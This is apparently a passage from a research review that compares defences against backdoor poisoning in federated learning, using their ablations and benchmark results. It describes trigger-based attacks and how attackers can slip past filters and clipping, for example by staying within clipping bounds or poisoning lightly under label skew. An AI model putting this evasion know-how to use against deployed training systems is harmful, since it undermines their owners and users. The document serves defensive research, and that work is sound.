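Raising FedSurrogate's readmission cap ζ from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 24.7% to 3.7%, with more than half of the drop between 0.3 and 0.4. With 16 honest clients, this reduced the number of wrongly flagged clients per round from about four to fewer than one. The true-positive rate was still 99.8% at 0.4 and declined only at 0.5, so Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4.

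The false-positive rates in the paper's main results on CIFAR-10 are higher than the 3.7% found when testing ζ. At the same ζ and share of poisoned data, the rate was 5.2% under the split-trigger attack, 8.3% under Neurotoxin and 9.1% under the full-trigger attack. Abacha and colleagues do not say which attack they used to test ζ. The difference between the two sets of results is too small to explain the fall from 24.7%, but 3.7% probably underestimates the share of honest clients that FedSurrogate flags. Abacha and colleagues also chose ζ on a dataset that they then used for the main comparison, which may favour their method there.

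The test of ζ measures only detection, but together with the ablation it suggests that flagging fewer honest clients has a limited effect on overall accuracy, at least at α = 0.5. At that setting, most classes are present at several clients, so the model can learn them even if the server excludes a few clients. Excluding honest clients could reduce accuracy more at α = 0.1, but neither paper ran its ablation at that value.

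### Selecting and replacing layers

Readmission gave FedSurrogate its largest gain, so replacing the critical layers of the remaining suspects must have added less than 1.56 points of accuracy. Abacha and colleagues used five critical layers in all their experiments, so they did not test how the result depends on that number.

They tested how the server should choose which trusted client donates the replacement layers. Choosing the client with the smallest cosine distance gave an accuracy of 87.92%, compared with 85.86% for the smallest Euclidean distance. The attack success rate was almost the same, at 1.59% with cosine distance and 1.56% with Euclidean distance.

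That difference of 2.06 points is surprisingly large. If the server replaces layers for four of 20 clients and trusts the other 16 fully, the four together contribute only about 7% of the average. Yet the choice of donor appears to matter more than the readmission step itself. Variation between runs may explain part of the difference, since Abacha and colleagues give only one figure for each method.

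In *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a defence for factories that compares the directions of clients' updates on several important layers and combines the results with a test of the updates' length. They ran each version five times on non-IID Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Removing the multi-layer detection lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when attackers sent random noise, 3.0 when they enlarged their updates and 5.7 when they reversed the signs.

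All three attacks are untargeted. A malicious client that plants a backdoor while also training on the main task may look normal on most layers, so the experiment supports inspecting several layers to defend against crude attacks but does not show that this stops backdoors.

### Removing or changing the clipping

AlignIns provides the clearest evidence that clipping can stop a backdoor. On non-IID CIFAR-10, its two tests alone left the attack success rate at 47.0%. Also clipping the accepted updates to their median length reduced it to 1.7%, while accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 82.9%. On IID data, where the tests already worked well, clipping made almost no difference.

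Clipping helped even though the attack in this experiment did not deliberately enlarge the malicious updates. It is applied after the filter, so it cannot change which updates the filter accepts in the same round. It probably helped by shrinking the malicious updates that had passed the filter, so less of the backdoor built up in the global model from one round to the next.

The result comes from one dataset and one attack, and some figures in the same ablation are irregular. Without clipping, the attack success rate was 47.0% when the sign test used the largest 30% of an update's entries, 77.9% with 50%, and 61.8% with 70%. If smaller entries only diluted the test, the rate should have been higher with 70% than with 50%. Chance may therefore have a large effect on the results of these incomplete versions, although the drop to 1.7% is larger than any difference among these three rates.

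In FLAME's ablation, clipping improved accuracy but not protection against backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues tested different amounts of noise using network traffic data from household devices, with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each cell again shows the attack success rate and then accuracy, in percent.

| Noise (σ) | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
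| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

With the filter in place, even the smallest amount of noise stopped the attack, so clipping could not add any protection. In a separate test on this dataset, the filter let no attackers through. It is unclear why clipping would help the model tolerate the same amount of noise so much better.

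Whether clipping worked depended on the bound. On the same traffic data, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed every time once attackers poisoned at least 35% of their data. Clipping to the median length stopped the attack and kept accuracy high.

Clipping gives FLAC a small and uneven benefit. When Yuan and colleagues removed it in tests on eight time-series datasets, average accuracy under attack fell from 63.15% to 61.51%. More than half of this loss came from the electricity dataset, where accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On a heartbeat dataset, accuracy rose by 4.4 points without clipping, which suggests that clipping had been removing useful contributions from honest clients.

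Other components of FLAC mattered much more. Removing the minimum spanning tree lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on average, and removing DBSCAN lowered it by 12.8. Replacing Adam, which clients use to train their models, with ordinary gradient descent lowered it by 16.5. Since Adam also speeds up training without an attack, part of that drop may be unrelated to defence. Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so these figures don't measure how often a backdoor succeeded.

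Removing clipping from the factory defence of Yin and colleagues lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, from 86.1% to 79.8%, when attackers enlarged their updates. That drop is well beyond the variation between runs. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points under random noise and 1.3 points under reversed signs, and the 1.3-point drop could be due to chance. These attacks, like those in their test of multi-layer detection, targeted overall accuracy and planted no backdoor.

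Yin and colleagues also tested four clipping bounds between 0.1 and 0.4 and found accuracies between 86.3% and 87.5%. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to the exact bound. However, they ran this test under the random-noise attack, where accuracy was 86.3% even without clipping. The choice of bound matters most against enlarged updates, which this test did not include.

**Whole-update versus per-layer clipping.** The literature search found no backdoor defence with per-layer bounds and no experiment that swaps one kind of clipping for the other in the same defence. Yin and colleagues inspect layers separately but apply a single bound to the complete update before aggregation. A fair test would keep the filter and the attack the same and choose layer bounds that allow the same total length as the whole-update bound. Otherwise, any difference could be due to stricter clipping.

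The closest experiment found, in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), sets clipping bounds by sender instead of by layer. The paper studies networks without a server, in which each participant combines its own model with its neighbours' updates. A single bound failed because a high one let malicious updates through and a low one slowed the participants' own learning. Using one bound for neighbours' updates and another for the participant's own model gave better accuracy under attack. This shows that separate bounds can help when they distinguish trusted from untrusted contributions. Per-layer bounds do not make this distinction, since every layer of a malicious update comes from the same attacker.

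### Components that depend on each other

How much a component helps depends on which others are present. An ablation that adds steps in a fixed order, as FedDLAD's does, therefore measures only what each step adds to the earlier ones. If the quartile step came first, the grouping might appear to contribute little.

The settings of the components matter as well. Nguyen and colleagues compared FLAME on CIFAR-10 with a simpler defence that always divided clients into two groups and used a fixed clipping bound and a fixed amount of noise. With the simpler defence, the attack succeeded on 51.9% of inputs and accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. Both defences use clustering, clipping and noise, so knowing a defence's components is not enough to predict how well it works. The comparison changed all three components at once, so it does not show which change mattered most.

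### Attackers who adapt

Most ablations keep the attack fixed when they remove a component, although a real attacker could adapt to the defence. In one exception, part of FLAME's ablation, Nguyen and colleagues simulated 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, and had each malicious client poison a random share of its data between 5% and 20%. FLAME's filter relies on a gap between honest and clearly poisoned models, and the resulting models filled that gap.

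With the filter alone, the attack succeeded on every input. The published detection rates imply that the filter rejected about 80 of the 120 honest clients and no attackers, so attackers supplied two thirds of the updates that were averaged. Adding clipping and noise reduced attack success to 0%, although the filter still performed almost as badly. In this case, the protection came from clipping and noise, which treat all accepted updates alike, and the filter did more harm than good. The experiment does not separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

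Abacha and colleagues tested attackers who knew how FedSurrogate works, but only against the complete defence. They credit its running average of clients' scores with detecting malicious updates that closely resemble honest ones. They did not repeat these attacks without the running average, so this explanation remains untested.

A fixed attack can also exaggerate the value of clipping. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the attackers enlarged their updates even when the server was going to clip them. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the clipping bound could instead construct the most harmful update that fits within it. The benefit of clipping would then be smaller than the 6.3-point difference.

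A stricter ablation would let the attacker adapt separately to each reduced version of a defence. The fully informed adversary that Fenaux and colleagues used would suit this, but none of the component tests described here used an attacker with that much information.

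## Comparisons run by the authors of new defences

Ablations measure the parts of one defence. To compare whole defences, researchers run them on the same data against the same attacks, often while proposing a defence of their own. The four comparisons below, from 2025 and 2026, all come from papers that propose a new defence. In each, the new defence has the best results overall, but the papers agree much less about the older defences.

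### FedSurrogate against seven rivals

Abacha and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. They divided four image datasets among the clients at α = 0.5: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The attackers used the full-trigger attack, the split-trigger attack and Neurotoxin. The comparison covered seven other defences, including FoolsGold, FLAME, FedGrad, AlignIns, FLShield, which checks updates against held-out data at trusted clients, and SPMC, which weights clients by how well they agree with groups of others.

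Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed the seventh rival, Snowball, in *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective*. In the first stage, each update votes for the updates most like it, and the server accepts the few with the most votes. In the second, a neural network learns how the accepted updates differ from one another, and the server uses it to accept more updates step by step. Qin and colleagues keep the first group small to exclude attackers, and rely on the second stage to include enough honest clients. Abacha and colleagues left out what they call the neural network's warm-up stage so that Snowball would fit into 100 rounds.

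Each cell shows the attack success rate and then main-task accuracy, in percent, averaged over the three attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.72 / 92.16 | 81.91 / 90.05 | 76.62 / 69.75 |
| FedSurrogate | 0.37 / 91.22 | 1.77 / 87.65 | 0.24 / 66.68 |
| FLAME | 0.71 / 88.59 | 1.79 / 83.30 | 0.29 / 56.75 |
| AlignIns | 0.26 / 90.97 | 60.67 / 87.59 | 0.18 / 65.44 |
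| FoolsGold | 0.46 / 91.02 | 25.87 / 86.34 | 3.60 / 66.41 |
| FedGrad | 33.65 / 88.12 | 33.89 / 81.74 | 33.46 / 55.02 |
| Snowball (modified) | 0.55 / 87.14 | 5.08 / 54.86 | 0.37 / 44.93 |
| FLShield | 75.65 / 91.71 | 75.98 / 89.86 | 73.10 / 69.69 |
| SPMC | 76.39 / 91.88 | 79.40 / 89.72 | 72.63 / 69.93 |

On IID data, FedSurrogate, AlignIns and FoolsGold perform almost equally. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.5), only FedSurrogate and FLAME still keep the average attack success rate below 2%, and FedSurrogate's accuracy is 4.35 points higher than FLAME's.

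The averages don't show some large differences between attacks. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with AlignIns, the split-trigger attack succeeded on only 1.03% of inputs, but the full-trigger attack succeeded on 87.76% and Neurotoxin on 93.23%. AlignIns stopped all three on CIFAR-100. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates point in more varied directions on CIFAR-100, which makes a tight group of attackers easier to isolate.

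FLShield and SPMC did little better than no defence, even on IID data. The methods may be weak against these attacks, or the settings that Abacha and colleagues used may not have suited them.

### Counting the benign clients that each defence flags

The table converts the false-positive rates for the full-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 into numbers of clients, which are easier to judge. With 16 benign clients, one wrongly flagged client per round equals 6.25 percentage points. FoolsGold only adjusts clients' weights, so Abacha and colleagues counted a client as flagged if its weight was below 0.5.

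| Defence | Benign clients flagged (of 16) | Attackers caught (of 4) | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.6% |
| FLAME | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.9% |
| FedGrad | 11.4 | 4.0 | 9.4 | 0.9% |
| Snowball (modified) | 14.0 | 4.0 | 20.4 | 5.0% |
| AlignIns | 6.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 87.8% |
| FoolsGold | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 70.4% |
| FLShield | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 99.7% |
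| SPMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.5% |

FLAME drops about five benign clients in each round, and the modified Snowball drops all but two. FedSurrogate flags one or two benign clients, which still have some influence through the layers it does not replace.

Among the four defences that caught practically every attacker, accuracy fell as the number of flagged benign clients rose. This pattern did not hold for the other defences. AlignIns flagged more benign clients than FLAME but lost 2.5 points of accuracy, compared with FLAME's 7.0. FLAME may have lost more because it also adds noise, and AlignIns may have lost less because it admitted most of the attackers, whose data were 70% clean and so helped with the main task. Abacha and colleagues attribute FLAME's loss to over-filtering, but they did not test its filter without the noise, so the filter's share of the loss is unknown.

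In this test, AlignIns removed a larger share of benign clients than of attackers, so the attackers' share of the accepted updates rose from 20% to about 22%.

The accuracy lost by excluding clients also depends on the dataset. FLAME flagged about five benign clients on each of the four datasets, but it lost an average of 0.26 points of accuracy on MNIST, 3.26 on Fashion-MNIST, 6.75 on CIFAR-10 and 13.00 on CIFAR-100. The modified Snowball lost 0.33 points on MNIST but 35.19 on non-IID CIFAR-10. On IID CIFAR-10 it lost 5.02, presumably because any two clients then have plenty of examples of every class. At α = 0.5, two clients may have almost no examples of some classes, and the global model shifts towards the classes they have.

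FLAME's false-positive rate stayed between 31.4% and 32.0% in all 12 tests. Its main cluster must contain at least 11 of the 20 clients, and a cluster of exactly 11, all benign, excludes five of the 16 benign clients, or 31.25%. FLAME therefore seems to have kept the smallest cluster its rules allow in almost every round, on both easy and hard datasets. The published algorithm can accept larger clusters, so a different implementation might exclude fewer benign clients.

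The modified Snowball's rate was just as constant, at 87.6% or 87.7%, which corresponds to two accepted clients per round. This is the rate to expect if the stage that enlarges the first group never ran. The result therefore reflects an incomplete Snowball and is poor evidence about the defence Qin and colleagues designed.

### Checking FedSurrogate's claims against its results

Several statements by Abacha and colleagues do not match their own tables:

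- **FLAME's loss of accuracy.** They give it as 4.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.93 on CIFAR-100, but these are the gaps between FLAME and FedSurrogate. Compared with undefended averaging, FLAME lost 6.75 and 13.00 points, so the mistake makes FLAME look better than it was.
- **The lowest false-positive rate in every test.** Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold had a rate of 1.0% and FedSurrogate 7.9%. FoolsGold also caught slightly more attackers, allowed fewer successful attacks and kept more accuracy, so it was better on all four measures. FLShield had a marginally lower rate against the full-trigger attack on Fashion-MNIST, at 1.0% compared with 1.1%.
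- **A false-positive rate below 10%.** This holds for the three main attacks, but the rate reached 16.4% on CIFAR-10 in a further test with a different attack. That is between two and three benign clients per round.
- **Accuracy within three points of undefended averaging.** The average loss on CIFAR-100 was 3.07 points.

None of these corrections changes the main result that FedSurrogate was the only defence to meet the authors' standard on all four datasets.

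A more serious limit is the number of attackers the defence can handle. On CIFAR-10, the full-trigger attack succeeded on less than 1.6% of inputs with up to seven attackers among the 20 clients, but on 15.32% with eight and 74.94% with nine, even though honest clients were still the majority. The clustering rule may explain the sudden failure, because it requires a trusted group to have at least 11 members. With nine attackers there are only 11 honest clients, so if one of them is unusual, the rest cannot form a valid group without an attacker.

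FedSurrogate handled larger federations better. As the number of clients rose from 20 to 100, with a fifth of them malicious, the attack success rate stayed between 1.39% and 2.49%. Accuracy fell from 87.92% to 77.44%, but it fell almost as much without any attack or defence, from 89.20% to 79.95%.

### FedDLAD at three levels of unevenness

Ding and colleagues tested the defences on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, α = 1 and IID data, so their results show how uneven data affects each defence. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then accuracy, both in percent. The IID column is for the full-trigger attack.

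| Defence | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 / 77.8 | 84.6 / 78.3 | 86.6 / 80.2 |
| FedDLAD | 2.5 / 74.6 | 3.8 / 75.1 | 3.3 / 79.3 |
| FLAME | 78.3 / 72.8 | 16.0 / 72.4 | 0.9 / 77.2 |
| FLTrust | 50.7 / 77.5 | 2.2 / 73.1 | 80.3 / 78.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 73.9 / 71.5 | 4.6 / 71.4 | 27.4 / 73.8 |
| Snowball | 72.2 / 72.3 | 54.6 / 75.7 | 31.7 / 79.6 |
| Krum | 2.1 / 45.6 | 0.6 / 44.9 | 1.1 / 69.5 |

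FedDLAD is the only defence in the table that stops the attack at all three levels without a large loss of accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 points at both non-IID settings and by 0.9 on IID data. It also did best on SVHN, the house-number dataset, at α = 0.5, with an attack success rate of 4.4% and an accuracy of 89.5%. FLTrust came close, with 6.2% and 88.4%, but it had clean data on the server. On IID CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped the full-trigger attack slightly better than FedDLAD.

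Some of the other results are hard to explain by how uneven the data are. FLTrust failed at α = 0.5, worked at α = 1 and failed on IID data, where its assumptions fit best. On MNIST, FLAME's attack success rate was 22.6% at α = 0.5 but 99.2% on the more even data at α = 1. If skew were the main cause, attack success rates should rise steadily as data become less even. Results may therefore vary widely between runs. The attack may also differ between data settings, since Ding and colleagues do not name the one they used on non-IID data. They compared defences across three named attacks only on IID data.

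The defences are ranked by a combined score, which adds the relative change in accuracy to the relative reduction in attack success. A nearly useless model can score well on this measure. At α = 0.5, Krum scores higher than FLTrust (0.562 against 0.402), although Krum's accuracy is only 45.6%. FedDLAD scores 0.930 and has good results for both accuracy and attack success, but the score alone doesn't show that.

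FedDLAD's pardon step is meant to reduce the number of benign clients excluded. Ding and colleagues do not report how many clients each defence flagged, so their results cannot show whether FedDLAD excludes fewer benign clients than the other defences.

### FedBAP and CLIP-Fed: treating the model as well

Two other new defences do more than sort clients into good and bad. In one of them, *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), clients search the global model for a pattern that behaves like a trigger, add a similar pattern to their own images, and train the model to classify these images correctly. The server averages all updates without inspecting or clipping them, so it excludes no benign client.

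Yan and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten per round. On non-IID CIFAR-10, FedBAP reduced the average success rate of a standard full-trigger attack from 97.88% to 1.55%. It also raised main-task accuracy from 85.77% without a defence to 89.98%.

The extra accuracy may come largely from extra training. From round 100 onwards, each client makes ten passes over its data in addition to the usual two. The rival methods did not include these extra passes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of more computation.

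*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIP-Fed, a defence that runs on the server. It filters clients with HDBSCAN, as FLAME does, then retrains the averaged model using guidance from CLIP, an existing model trained on images and text. A generative model produces the images for retraining, so the server needs no client data. CLIP-Fed therefore combines filtering with later retraining, as Fenaux and colleagues recommend, but uses generated images in place of a clean dataset.

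On non-IID CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed averaged 80.2% accuracy and 1.6% attack success over four attacks, compared with 72.3% and 3.6% for FLAME and 78.5% and 55.0% without a defence. Its attack success rate stayed below 3% at all three levels of data unevenness that Gai and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the retraining, which does not depend on how data are distributed across clients. As with FedBAP, accuracy probably exceeded the undefended level because the defence had an additional resource, CLIP's prior knowledge.

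Both papers test an attack concentrated in a few layers. It got past most of the competing defences in Yan and colleagues' tests, but in Gai and colleagues' tests it succeeded on only 10% to 14% of inputs even without a defence.

The headline figures in both papers depend on which defence is used for comparison. Yan and colleagues report that FedBAP improves on FLIP, another defence that trains on clients, by more than 97 percentage points against one attack. On CIFAR-100, however, FLAME limited the same attack to a 1.26% success rate, compared with 2.55% for FedBAP, though FLAME's accuracy was 15 points lower. In their summary, Gai and colleagues report CLIP-Fed's average gains over FLAME on CIFAR-10 and over FedCPA on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. The summary includes no gains for CIFAR-100, where FedCPA was about three points more accurate than CLIP-Fed and kept every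 attack's success rate below 1.2%.

### The same rival, four different results

All four papers tested FLAME on non-IID CIFAR-10, so their results for it can be compared. The figures from three of the papers are for the full-trigger attack, while Ding and colleagues do not name the attack they used. Each cell again gives attack success followed by accuracy, in percent.

| Comparison | Clients | No defence | FLAME |
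|---|---|---|---|
| Abacha and colleagues | 20, all selected | 99.8 / 90.3 | 1.9 / 83.2 |
| Gai and colleagues | 100 | 96.1 / 78.9 | 3.6 / 70.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | 50, with 25 selected | 85.4 / 77.8 | 78.3 / 72.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | 100, with 10 selected | 97.9 / 85.8 | 93.4 / 78.0 |

FLAME nearly eliminates the backdoor in two of the papers and hardly affects it in the other two. The accuracy it loses varies much less, from five to eight points, so the accuracy loss is a more reliable finding than any single figure for how well FLAME protects against the backdoor.

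The disagreement may come partly from different ways of creating non-IID data. Ding and colleagues also found FLAME effective on IID CIFAR-10, as did Yan and colleagues, who reported an attack success rate of 3.5%. For non-IID data, Abacha and colleagues and Ding and colleagues used the Dirichlet method, Yan and colleagues used a different method with its own parameter, and Gai and colleagues used a "pathological" split. Qin and colleagues argue that a pathological split helps filters like FLAME's because client updates easily form distinct clusters.

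But Abacha and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used α = 0.5 and made a fifth of the clients malicious, and their results still differed by 76 points. They used different networks, triggers and client selection. They may also have implemented FLAME differently, because its description doesn't make clear whether the server compares updates or complete models.

Snowball's results vary similarly between tests. It mostly blocked the backdoor but ruined accuracy in Abacha and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. It kept most of the accuracy in Ding and colleagues' test but let the backdoor through.

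### Why these comparisons favour the new method

Authors know their own method best and improve it until it works in their experiments, but they rarely have a reason to spend the same effort on a rival. Abacha and colleagues tuned FedSurrogate's readmission threshold on CIFAR-10 but describe no such search for the other defences. In their tests with more attackers, Yan and colleagues even adjusted FedBAP for individual attacks. They raised a setting that controls its strength from 1 to 1.5 for one attack and to 3 for another, because these attacks were more sophisticated. The operator of a real server would not know which attack to expect. Too low a value lets the backdoor return, and Yan and colleagues found that a value of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy.

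The authors also choose the attacks. In Abacha and colleagues' experiments, malicious clients trained for more passes than honest ones, which probably helps FedSurrogate's second check. Nguyen and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers mostly build defences on observations and assumptions about known attacks instead of a thorough understanding of how attacks work. A comparison that uses the same known attacks cannot reveal this weakness. FedSurrogate kept the success rate below 2.6% against attackers with full knowledge of it, but Abacha and colleagues designed those attacks themselves.

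Altering a competing defence can affect a comparison more than tuning it does. Abacha and colleagues, for example, tested Snowball with a part missing. They had a practical reason, disclosed the change in a footnote and marked the name in their tables, but a reader who looks only at the averages would conclude that Snowball severely reduces accuracy.

Small differences may also be due to chance. In Abacha and colleagues' tests with 20 clients, undefended training on CIFAR-10 reached 90.25% accuracy under the full-trigger attack and 89.20% without an attack. The attackers' extra training passes may have raised accuracy, but a gap of about one point between two defences is weak evidence that one is better.

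These problems are common. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About half used IID data, about 40% used simple attacks such as flipping labels or sending random noise, and about 30% relied on MNIST. MNIST is so easy that a model may resist an attack without much help from the defence. The review's experiments concern untargeted attacks, so they do not measure how much such choices make a backdoor defence look better than it is.

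The four comparisons here avoid the worst of these choices, since all use non-IID data, established backdoor attacks and datasets harder than MNIST. But they use only images and at most 100 clients. Federations of phones are typically much larger, and only 24% of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested federations of that size.

All four also report accuracy only as an average over the whole test set. Khan and colleagues found that just 4% of papers measured the model's performance for individual clients, and they also recommend reporting accuracy for each class. Per-class accuracy would show whether a defence preserves average accuracy while lowering accuracy on rare classes.

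## Independent tests on non-IID data

Researchers who test existing defences without promoting one of their own have less reason to favour any of them. Ye and colleagues give the most detailed results of this kind for non-IID data. Two software benchmarks that run many attacks and defences under the same conditions add further results. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests the usual arrangement with a central server, and *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tests networks in which clients exchange models directly. *BackDFL* is not entirely independent, because one of its 13 defences is the authors' own variant of an older one.

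### Nine defences under three kinds of skew

Ye and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and selected 25 per round. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its data, and all clients trained for three passes. The study used two handwriting datasets (EMNIST and FEMNIST), three photograph datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10) and LOAN, a table of loan applications.

The tests used two kinds of label skew. Clients either held only two or three classes each, in equal amounts, or received shares of each class drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1 or 0.5. For feature skew, the images had random noise added, more at some clients than at others. For quantity skew, only the amount of data varied between clients.

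The table summarises the results, mainly for CIFAR-10. The percentages are attack success rates with the defence in place. A defence "held" if it kept this rate below 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 3%. Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by its true-positive rate instead, because it needs several rounds of history before it works.

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | distances between updates | held in most settings; 91.87% at α = 0.1 |
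| FreqFed | the same distances, after converting updates into frequencies | held in most settings; 93.45% at α = 0.1 |
| FLDetector | whether an update fits the client's previous one | held in most settings; 96.3% at α = 0.1 |
| FLShield | each model's loss on other clients' data, class by class | held in most settings; above 93% at α = 0.1 and with two classes per client |
| FoolsGold | similarity between last layers | held with added noise and quantity skew; above 92% with label skew |
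| CrowdGuard | internal activations on other clients' data | held only with added noise; above 90% otherwise |
| FL-Defender | distances between last layers | failed throughout; above 95% with label skew |
| FLTrust | distance from the server's clean update | failed throughout; above 92% |
| Multi-metrics | several distances, summed over all other clients | failed in most settings, usually above 90% |

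Label skew harmed the defences most, and the harm grew as the skew increased. Added noise made almost no difference compared with IID data. Quantity skew had an intermediate effect, weakening FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard, although FLAME still caught most attackers on CIFAR-10.

A defence generally needed a true-positive rate above 95% to succeed. With an average of 7.5 attackers per round, it could miss no more than about one attacker every three rounds. FLTrust caught only 45% to 55% of the attackers.

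All the main tests used the split-trigger attack. Ye and colleagues argue that a defence that cannot stop it will do no better against more advanced attacks. Success against it may not carry over to other attacks, however. In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, for example, FoolsGold held the split-trigger attack to 5.7% on non-IID CIFAR-10, while the full-trigger attack reached 70.4%.

### Harder tasks also break defences

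Defences can fail for reasons other than uneven data. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but 4.5 times as many images, and they are more varied. The defences failed on it in almost every setting, and FLShield failed even on IID data. Larger networks also led to more failures. Ye and colleagues explain that honest clients' training diverges more on a complex task, which makes these clients harder to tell from attackers.

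They also found slightly worse results on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although FoolsGold and AlignIns both did better on CIFAR-100 in Abacha and colleagues' tests.

LOAN assigns each client the applications from one US state, so the differences between clients are real, not simulated. Only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded on LOAN, although both had failed under label skew. Both examine the last layer, which reflects a client's mix of classes as well as any backdoor. The states have similar mixes of classes, so the backdoor stood out. An operator therefore needs to know how the clients' data differ, because a defence's average rank across datasets is not enough to choose by.

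### Where defences start to fail

Ye and colleagues tested three of the best defences on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 to find the point at which they fail. They lowered α from 1.0 to 0.1 in one series of tests and the number of classes per client from ten to one in another. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once α fell below about 0.4, and in the series that varied the number of classes, it failed only when each client had a single class.

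Label skew alone does not easily explain these two limits. FLAME fails at α = 0.1 but holds when each client has two equally common classes, although the label skew is similar. Two random images from one client share a class about 55% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The difference is likely due to the amount of data per client. Clients with two classes each hold the same number of images, whereas dividing each class at α = 0.1 leaves some clients with very few. Ye and colleagues found that malicious clients with little data send updates that carry less of the backdoor and are closer to honest ones. FLAME's failure at α = 0.1 may therefore come from the combination of label and quantity skew. FLShield fails with two classes per client as well, so it seems to be sensitive to label skew itself.

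The point of failure also depends on the rest of the setup. In *Buffer is All You Need*, which proposes a new defence, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, beyond the limit that Ye and colleagues found. FLAME held the split-trigger attack to 10.6%, but the malicious clients poisoned half of their data instead of a fifth, which probably made them easier to detect.

### Why heavier poisoning is easier to detect

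Ye and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data at malicious clients from 10% to 50%. As the share rose, the attack success rate against FLAME, FoolsGold, FLDetector and FLShield tended to fall. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed completely when attackers poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded when they poisoned 40% or 50%.

Extra training by malicious clients had a similar effect. With two classes per client, FLAME failed when malicious clients trained for one pass and succeeded when they trained for three, six or nine. Both changes put more of the backdoor into the malicious updates, which made them differ more from honest ones. FLTrust, Multi-metrics, FL-Defender and CrowdGuard failed whatever the attackers did.

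The attacker chooses how much data to poison and how long to train, so a defence that works only against heavy poisoning offers little security. These choices also affect the comparisons in the previous section. Abacha and colleagues' attackers should be easier to detect than those in Ye and colleagues' default setting, because they poisoned more of their data and trained for longer.

### Why the signals fail

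Each defence relies on a sign that distinguishes attackers from honest clients, and label skew can produce the same sign at honest clients.

Defences that compare updates become less reliable as label skew grows because honest updates spread out, as described earlier. FLAME handles moderate skew because its clustering algorithm treats clients that are hard to group as malicious, which excludes attackers but also unusual honest clients. At α = 0.1, honest and malicious updates overlap too much for this to work.

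FLShield and CrowdGuard test each client's model on other clients' data. A benign model trained mostly on images of ships tends to classify everything as a ship, much as a backdoored model favours the attacker's target class. It also has high loss on classes that were rare in its training data, which FLShield treats as a sign of an attack.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the recent changes in the global model, using the same correction for all clients. When labels are skewed across clients, that correction doesn't fit all of them, so honest clients' updates also deviate from the predictions.

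In the most extreme non-IID case, each client holds only one class. Ye and colleagues combined this with an edge-case attack, in which malicious clients give a false label to unusual images that honest clients rarely have. Every client then assigns a single label to images that nobody else holds, so no other client has the data to tell whether the label is right. For example, an honest client may label all its images "frog", and an attacker may do the same with images that are not frogs.

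The only defence that stopped this attack was FoolsGold, which worked because the attackers drew their images from the same source and sent very similar updates. The attack misled FLDetector and FLShield because the global model learned little from the scattered honest clients and more from the consistent attackers, which made the attackers' updates easier to predict and gave their models lower losses. Ye and colleagues note that attackers could defeat FoolsGold by adding random noise to their updates.

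This case is a practical counterpart to the theoretical error floor, as both arise because honest and malicious clients can send the same updates. But it does not cover every backdoor. No honest client adds a coloured square to its images and relabels them, so an artificial trigger makes a malicious client's training data different from an honest client's, even if current defences cannot detect that difference in the updates.

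### BackFed: filters that remove the wrong clients

Dao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients at α = 0.5, made ten of the clients malicious and selected ten of the 100 per round. They first trained the model for 2,000 rounds without attackers, then ran each defence for 300 rounds to let it stabilise before a 300-round attack. During the attack, malicious clients poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each training batch.

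The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The middle columns are for the full-trigger attack and rounds with at least one attacker. DeepSight, which the previous sections did not cover, clusters clients by how their models behave.

| Defence | Attackers caught | Flagged clients that were attackers | Full trigger succeeded | Split trigger succeeded |
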